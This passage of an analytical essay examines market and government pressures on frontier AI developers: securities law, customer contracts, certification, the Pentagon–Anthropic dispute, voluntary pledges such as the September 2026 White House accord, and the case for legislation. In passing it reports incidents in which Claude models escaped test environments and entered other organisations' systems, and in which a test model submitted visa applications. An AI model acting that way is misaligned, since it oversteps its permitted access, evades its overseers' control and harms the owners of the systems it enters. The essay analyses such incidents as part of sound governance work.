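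Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), and the number of proposals submitted fell from 951 to about 789. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* shows the effect at Amazon, which tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, though shareholders still voted on four of them. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them.

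Privately held developers don't face such votes. Cihon and colleagues suggest that investors in these companies may have more influence, because a young company has fewer sources of funding. That influence helps only if the investors value safeguards more than speed.

### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which exposed it to pressure from shareholder lawsuits. Under American law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the offering documents without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to show intent or recklessness. The law protects many predictions that come with adequate warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering.

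These rules penalize some false claims about safety. They may help explain why Anthropic's November filings went further than its August risk report on how much AI was speeding up its research, though METR's review may have contributed too. A company mostly risks criticism if it understates such a development in a risk report, but it risks a lawsuit if it does so to people buying its shares. In the earlier terms, securities law increases the penalty for faking a practice, and lawyers who can demand internal documents increase q, the chance of exposing it.

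Liability for misleading investors can cover statements about safety. In 2022, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety.

Securities law gives a company a reason to describe its practices accurately, but no reason to adopt better ones. A company can protect itself by promising less, or by warning investors that it may change its safety framework whenever competition requires, so lawyers preparing a stock market listing have good reason to prefer vague commitments. Shareholders can sue only over their own losses, so their lawsuits do little to encourage practices that protect the public without affecting the share price.

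### What business customers can demand

A business that buys access to a model can write requirements into the contract, such as a right to see test results or prompt notice of security incidents. Existing contracts suggest that most buyers lack the bargaining power to demand much. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. Large companies accept limits they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell frontier models.

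Customers have won one important concession from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, which promise to cover claims that their models infringed someone's intellectual property. Customers had reason to insist, since a copyright holder could sue them directly. The promise doesn't cover deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks.

It is easier for customers to ask for a certificate than for a special contract. ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what it documents. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification, which no law required. Certification appeals to developers because they can use one audit to answer the same questions from thousands of customers, which lowers the cost of satisfying each one. Buyers can also find certified suppliers without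 investigating them. Since June 2026, companies have been able to display AIUC-1 certification in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

An ISO 42001 audit checks whether a company has a working management system. It doesn't establish that the company's models are safe, and the company largely decides how much risk to accept. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* contrasts this with AIUC-1, which tests how an agent behaves under attack. AIUC-1 is more informative for a business worried that a customer-service agent will invent a refund policy. But when a software company passes, that is little evidence of how well the developer of the underlying model protects its weights, and no evidence of whether that developer would pause if its next model were dangerous.

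### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Customers can also punish a company for its safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on terms of use (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose business beyond the original contract.

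The department made two designations on separate legal grounds, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

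The reward r was negative for this safeguard, but Anthropic kept its limits, which suggests that it valued them for reasons besides sales. Other developers could see what such limits might cost, and a company with less money or weaker convictions might drop its own. A government could also use its buying power to improve safety. The security condition on federal sales that RAND's researchers considered would do this, but only if the department wanted security more than unrestricted access.

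### The boycott of ChatGPT

Consumers reacted to the same dispute in the opposite way. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic's talks collapsed in February 2026, and QuitGPT, an existing campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, suddenly attracted much more attention. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days, OpenAI amended its agreement to add explicit language against domestic surveillance.

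This is probably the best example of consumers affecting a safeguard at a frontier developer, though OpenAI's staff and the press were criticising the agreement at the same time. The effect on OpenAI's business is less clear. A large percentage rise in uninstalls can still involve few people if uninstalls are normally rare, and ChatGPT remained by far the larger service.

The boycott also had an unusually simple cause. People could understand the use of AI in surveillance and weapons without knowing anything about AI governance, and they could switch to a competitor in a few minutes. Cihon and colleagues expect the public to react mainly to how companies use AI, because people see little of the earlier stages of development. Hundreds of thousands of people seem unlikely to delete an app because its developer's risk report had no outside reviewer.

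### What buyers and insurers can observe and price

Buyers and insurers have a reason to pay for a practice if they can check whether an AI company follows it and would lose money if the company didn't. Few recommended practices meet both conditions.

| Practice | How a buyer or insurer can check it | What they lose without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Test the finished product themselves | Money, when the product fails or someone misuses it |
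| Incident reporting | Require notice in the contract, though they may not learn of a breach | Time to limit their own losses |
| Security of model weights | Rely on an auditor or certificate | Fairly little, since a theft mainly harms the developer and the public |
| System cards and risk reports | Read them, but verify only some of the claims | Information, which matters most to investors |
| Whistleblower protection | Read the policy, but rarely see how the company applies it | An early warning they may never know they missed |
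| Conditions for halting development | Read the promise, but not test it in advance | Usually nothing, and a halt would cost them a new model |

An outside audit can make several of these practices easier to check, but customers will pay for one only if it examines risks that could cause them losses. Board oversight is visible mainly to investors, who can learn from company filings that a committee exists but not whether it ever overrules the chief executive.

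Markets are most likely to reward product testing, which AIUC-1 already links to insurance. Incident notices are probably next, since a customer can ask for them in an ordinary contract. Markets are least likely to reward a promise to halt development. A halt would mostly protect people who have no contract with the developer, while the developer's customers would have to wait for the model and its shareholders would lose the sales.

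## Promises brokered by governments

Customers and insurers have little reason to pay for a promise to halt development, but governments have already obtained one. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, had proposed the same text to all of them.

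Supporters of government-brokered promises expect them to include commitments that few companies would make alone, because a government can bring competitors together and offer them something in return. The pledges so far differ greatly in what companies have to do and in whether anyone could tell if a company broke them.

### What a government can offer

Companies can sign a pledge long before a legislature could pass a law. According to reports collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the White House accord of September 2026 at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, who visited Washington the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then reportedly drafted the accord. Congress was at an impasse. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson,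 told reporters that technological progress had made the House AI task force's proposals obsolete.

A government can also get several competitors to sign on the same day, so each gives up less of an advantage. An official invitation makes a meeting between competitors easier to defend under antitrust law, though it doesn't exempt them from it. These pledges are still weaker than the conditional promise in the earlier two-company example, because neither the Seoul text nor the 2026 accord releases a company if a rival drops out. A company that doubts its rivals therefore has a reason to quietly do less.

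In return, companies get things that only a government can give, such as the status of signing a document beside a president. They can also get access to federal capabilities. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing among those that no private company can replicate. The European Commission offered lighter treatment to companies that signed its code of practice. During the first year, it would assume they were acting in good faith if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment.

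The largest reward for signing a pledge may be a lower chance of regulation. Suppose a law would cost a company 10, in the units of the two-company example, and signing lowers the chance of such a law from 30% to 10%. Signing is then worth (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2 to the company, the same outside reward that made adoption the better choice in that example. But the company earns this reward by signing, so it has a reason to do the promised work only if the government would notice a breach and start considering a law again.

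A government can easily give this reward away by promising not to regulate. On the day of the White House signing, President Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. If a company already considers a law very unlikely, a pledge can't make it much less likely. The companies still had to consider Congress, the states, future presidents and voters. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

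The accord has some support from opponents of heavier regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Cato could be expected to like a voluntary agreement, so its reservation is more informative than its praise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

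### The pledges compared

The table covers the main pledges since 2023, along with the American testing scheme, which companies join one model at a time.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What they promise | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Eight pledges, including testing before release and protection of model weights | None | Nobody | None stated |
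| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework, and no model whose risks exceed its thresholds | February 2025, for the framework | Anyone who reads the framework | None |
| G7 reporting framework, February 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Public answers to a standard questionnaire | April 2025, for the first round | Readers, who can compare answers | None |
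| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | More than two dozen companies | Documentation and a copyright policy, plus risk management for the most capable models | The AI Act's own dates, from August 2025 | The Commission's AI Office | Fines for breaking the Act |
| US testing window, June 2026 | Companies that volunteer a model | Government access for up to 30 days before release | Before each release | Government testers | None stated |
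| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | None at first, then dates in December and January | An auditor the company hires | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten companies, six to nine governments | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and shared warnings | None | Nobody yet | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Reports disagree | Ten principles for human-centred AI | None | Nobody | None |

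Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the broad 2023 commitments. The Biden administration announced their names in a White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. Several pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect. Some pledges were almost impossible to break because they were so loosely defined. For example, companies promised to invest in cybersecurity, but no figure or standard defined how much would be enough.

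In Seoul, governments narrowed their requests to focus on one document, which each company had to publish before the next summit. Companies also had to describe how they involved outsiders, such as governments and academics, in assessing risk, and what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, though each company set its own thresholds.

The G7 framework makes companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions. A reader can, for example, put two companies' descriptions of their incident procedures side by side. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework and publishes the answers, but it doesn't inspect the companies to check that their answers are true.

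The European code is by far the most detailed, and took about ten months to draft. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each such model before they put it on the market. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the AI Act itself up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

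These demands drove some companies away. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and measures that went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that the rest would harm innovation, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories.

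The American testing window comes from an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which the White House issued at the start of June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Government testers can examine the model itself, which is better evidence than a company's description of it. But the administration has kept the scheme's rules private, so outsiders can't tell what a company agreed to, let alone whether it complied. The scheme may therefore raise the chance that officials expose a false claim (q, in the earlier terms), but hardly raise it for customers or the press.

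Compliance with the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is hard to check, mainly because of its wording. In the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers make fairly firm commitments to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets no evaluators in could argue that it need not change. Developers only "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and rigorous internal testing.

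The list of signatories differs between published copies of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and says others may still join. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text includes verification among the areas that urgently need results. Neither list includes Google, Meta, xAI or the US government.

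The Dumfries House Principles are not strictly a government pledge. King Charles III convened AI leaders in Scotland in September, and a British charity then ran confidential talks (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says the principles carry no penalties, but suggests that people could later quote them back at the companies.

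People can hold companies to a promise only if they know which companies made it, and reports conflict on who signed the UK's AI principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC for a group of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. If so, a company that helped draft them may never have promised to follow them.

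### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. No Chinese or European developer signed it.

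*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, before the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. Some of the same executives had been calling for the industry to slow down, but they did not commit to this in the accord.

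Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, according to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- Internal controls. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
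- An internal team. Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks arrange their risk controls in a similar way. If staff miss a fault, the internal team, the auditor or the directors may still catch it. But everyone in this chain checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so lax controls could pass every check if they run as designed. The four layers also omit several of the practices that experts recommend most, including incident reporting, security for model weights and protection for whistleblowers.

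Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already doing some of this or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, already had outside evaluators. The accord could make more difference at xAI, where a few months earlier reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A pledge can therefore be useful even when it requires little change from the most careful signatory.

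The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

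Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when more capable models would make incidents like the recent hacks more serious. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete would reduce the harm.

### The task force and its dates

At the signing, Trump talked about a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. Within days he instead announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

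The task force soon went beyond the accord. After a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes.

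On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair, is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

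The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. The table combines the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) with the points that the published commitments don't settle.

| Date | Commitment for each company | Still unspecified |
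| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large it must be, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six share one standard or each company writes its own |
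| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet, and whether it reports publicly |

The last item is weaker than the others because each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Independence may also mean less at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace any director who becomes inconvenient.

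The accord remained nonbinding after the deadlines were set, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's article appeared on 6 December, more than three weeks before the first deadline.

### What hiring an auditor could mean

The auditor could be the most valuable part of the accord, because it could catch a company that fakes the other layers. How likely that is depends on details that the companies and the White House haven't settled.

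The auditor's role is still unsettled. Under the September text, an outside "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether a company's controls work, but under the December statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A large accounting firm could probably assess controls by examining procedures and records once a year. Monitoring model safety requires continuing access to the models and people who know how to test them, and few organisations have both.

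The accord also has no rule on who counts as independent. A company could hire a firm that already earns large consulting fees from it, or keep an evaluator it has worked with for years. It could also restrict the auditor to documents it has chosen. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as requiring deep access to non-public information, so a review restricted in this way wouldn't count as one, but it would still seem to satisfy the accord.

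A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Developers update their models every few months, so an audit that began in January could describe a model that customers no longer use by the time the auditor reports.

The audit results may also stay private, because auditors report to the board committee and none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish the findings. Yet the signatories say the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence. An unpublished audit can help directors who want to fix a problem, but outsiders have little more than the company's word that the audit took place.

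### Making a pledge checkable

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was the easiest of these pledges to check, because anyone could look for the document on the due date. But outsiders might not notice if a company published a framework and then ignored it.

The easiest part of a pledge to improve is its wording. "Publish", "hire" and "give access to" describe acts that either happen or don't, while phrases like "recognize the importance of", "aim to" and "where appropriate" describe attitudes or leave the judgement to the company. A pledge also needs one official text and one public list of names, which the Paris Call and the Dumfries principles both lack. Standard questions, like those in the G7 framework, help readers notice when a company has avoided a subject.

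Someone with access has to check practices inside a company. The European code handles this best because it sets conditions for the evaluators and has a public authority that receives the reports. The American testing window gives officials access but gives the public almost no information. A good pledge would combine the two by letting an evaluator see confidential material and then publish a conclusion, with a note of what the company removed.

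Someone also has to respond when a company breaks its promise. Breaking a pledge can have consequences even if the pledge states no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, can sue companies for deceiving the public, and has done so over broken privacy promises. Duball observed that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The government can also punish a company informally, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But informal punishment depends on the administration's mood, and a company can't easily predict whether a broken safety promise or an unrelated quarrel will lead to it.

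An administration may also be reluctant to embarrass its partners. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. At the same White House event, Trump asked the companies to help make data centres popular. Both facts are reasons to prefer a pledge that journalists and competitors can check for themselves, though neither shows that officials will overlook a missed deadline.

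A few additions could make the auditor clause much easier to check. Each company could promise to name its auditor by 31 December, disclose any other business it has with the auditor, give the auditor access to specified models and records for six months, and publish the auditor's conclusion by 31 July. Outsiders could check most of this from public documents, and the auditor could report whether it received the promised access.

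Fewer companies would probably sign if the terms were more precise. Six competitors agreed to two general pages within days, while Meta turned down the detailed European code and xAI accepted one chapter of it. Governments may reasonably start with loose terms so that every company takes part. A refusal to sign stricter terms would then identify the companies unwilling to let anyone check their compliance. The six signatories could tighten their terms without a new law, since they have already agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

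## The case for law instead of promises

The companies that signed the White House accord could tighten it without a new law, but they could also legally abandon it. Critics of voluntary adoption consider this freedom to withdraw the basic flaw in every company safety promise.

Many defenders of safety frameworks agree that promises aren't enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. But he expected company policies to make good regulation easier, because officials can learn from them what companies already do, and because the policies can improve step by step. Critics expect promises to hinder legislation, and they have other objections that would matter even if Christiano were right.

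### Promises that a company can rewrite

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the best-known version of this objection in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. But the text had always let Anthropic revise it. Habryka concluded that the company would pause only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't. He compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them all.

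Karnofsky replied that "we can revise anytime" was not remotely accurate. He had started pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. This shows that publishing a policy does make it somewhat harder to change. But the difficulty came from inside Anthropic, and a company whose staff cared less could change its policy much faster. The objection is most serious for promises that may become very expensive, such as a pause, because a company will have the most reason to revise them.

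### Standards that a company sets for itself

Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, complained that the policies named warning signs without stating how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that a model at the ASL-3 level could survive on its own outside the company. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactors to be designed so that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. If a company gives no figure, outsiders can't show that it has exceeded its limit, and the company can choose whichever safeguards it finds affordable.

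Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". METR's outline allowed a company to continue with a dangerous model if less careful competitors were racing ahead, provided it told its board, its employees and the authorities. Campos argued that this clause "kills commitments" because every company thinks of itself as one of the careful ones. He suggested that companies instead promise to follow strict safety measures if all their large competitors did too, with reliable enforcement and government approval under antitrust law.

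His demand for numbers is harder to meet than the nuclear comparison suggests, because nobody has decades of operating data on frontier models. He asked forecasters and researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction, and their answers were several times higher than 1%, but an informal poll of acquaintances is a poor basis for a legal limit. Legislators haven't solved this problem yet either, since California's SB 53 also lets each developer define its own thresholds.

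### Decisions that outsiders can't contest

A company could fully keep strict promises and still decide alone what risks everyone else should bear. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI against six conditions that political theorists set for legitimate authority. Company commitments fail four of the conditions, the worst result in the sample. The table compares company commitments with two legal systems that the paper also rates.

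| Test | What it asks | Company commitments | EU AI Act | US rules for AI medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Do those in charge give public reasons that the people affected could accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what happened, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
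| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does something else still work if one part fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Rost designed the tests and is the only rater. He acknowledges that his sample can't show whether company commitments do badly because they are voluntary or because they cover the most capable models. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He writes that companies report on themselves without outside verification, but METR has since published several critical reviews of Anthropic. These reviews still don't let anyone outside the company overturn its decisions.

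The table also shows that passing a law isn't enough. Rost rates the EU AI Act lower partly because it relies heavily on companies' own assessments, and because only three of the 27 member states had named both required authorities by early 2025. Medical device regulation rates higher because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. A law that only requires companies to publish documents would not address most of Rost's objection.

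### Effort that could have gone into law

Habryka also called the work on company policies a wasteful detour. He thinks advocates should have told lawmakers directly that AI poses extreme risks, and asked for measures that slow its development immediately, such as liability for harm, limits on new data centres or taxes on chips. He cites California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill with strong liability provisions, and the EU AI Act as evidence that such direct measures got further than laws triggered by a model's abilities.

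Karnofsky disagrees about what those laws show. He thinks the idea of testing for dangerous abilities and applying matching safeguards prepared the way for much of what has passed. Neither of them can show what the same people would have achieved by lobbying instead. A legislature did pass SB 1047, which included liability, but the governor's veto is evidence of how hard that route was.

The most serious charge is that promises make legislation less likely, because lawmakers can point to them as a reason to wait. Campos expected a related problem, that companies would lobby for a weak version of their own policies and lawmakers would accept it because the difference between a weak and a strong policy lies in technical details. Promises could then limit what a law requires as well as delay it.

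### From company policy to statute

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the working group that produced the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 followed a few months later.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) closely resembles earlier company policies. For example, it requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks had used tiers since 2023. Legislators would have had little reason to mention tiers if companies hadn't been using them. The table compares the law with the five elements METR proposed in 2023.

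| METR's 2023 element | What a large developer must do under SB 53 | What the developer still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | Describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie |
| Protections | Describe its safeguards and its security for unreleased weights | How strong they are |
| Evaluations | Summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model | Which tests to run |
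| Response, including a pause | Describe how it reviews the assessments before deploying a model | Whether it would ever pause |
| Accountability | Describe its internal governance and use of third parties, and explain major changes to its framework within 30 days | How much outsiders see |

The legislature also removed or weakened some of the bill's more demanding parts. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had chosen that date to give the auditing industry time to grow. Late amendments listed by the California Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also changed the rule on risk assessments for models used inside the company, so that companies send confidential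 summaries to a state office instead of disclosing the assessments publicly.

Legislators required the published framework, which a dozen companies had already adopted, but not the audit, which almost none had. Christiano's side would predict this, since companies had shown that the framework was practical. It also fits Campos's fear that a voluntary practice would limit what the law required.

In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom offered the law as a model for use "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Other states have since gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed with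 SB 315 in July 2026. California had dropped a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers less than a year earlier. SB 315 is the first state law to include one, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The link to the European law is looser. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, two years before any company had a safety framework, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models later. Williams and Freund nevertheless describe company frameworks as a foundation for the Act, as well as for the California and New York laws. The code of practice reflects company practice more clearly, since it calls for developers of the most capable models to have a safety framework.

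### Whether promises delayed the law

In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that the AI Act use codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on binding rules the next month.

Companies have also used voluntary commitments to argue against particular legal duties. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat developers as complying with its requirements if they had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which were voluntary. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid duplicate and conflicting rules. The legislature accepted only a narrow version of this idea. Under SB 53, a developer may follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard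 is at least roughly as strict, and violating that standard counts as violating the state law.

The veto of SB 1047 is the most important defeat for regulation in this period, but it offers little support for the argument that voluntary promises delay legislation. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He didn't argue that companies' promises had made the bill unnecessary.

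In Washington it is harder to separate cause from effect. President Trump promised not to limit AI development on the day six companies signed the September accord, but his administration had opposed most AI regulation long before that. The accord gave the administration something to offer a worried public, which may have made inaction easier to defend. Some members of Congress have also tried to override state laws without waiting for a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that differing state rules would slow innovation, an argument that did not depend on company promises.

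This evidence shows that governments and companies have used voluntary commitments as an argument against binding rules, but not that the argument stopped any law. Lobbying often happens in private, however, and a bill that nobody introduced because a pledge seemed sufficient would leave little trace.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for federal legislation. They may be sincere, since, as in the earlier example with two competing companies, both can gain from a law that makes them adopt a practice neither would adopt alone. But each company also has reason to prefer a law that requires what it already does and prevents states from requiring more.

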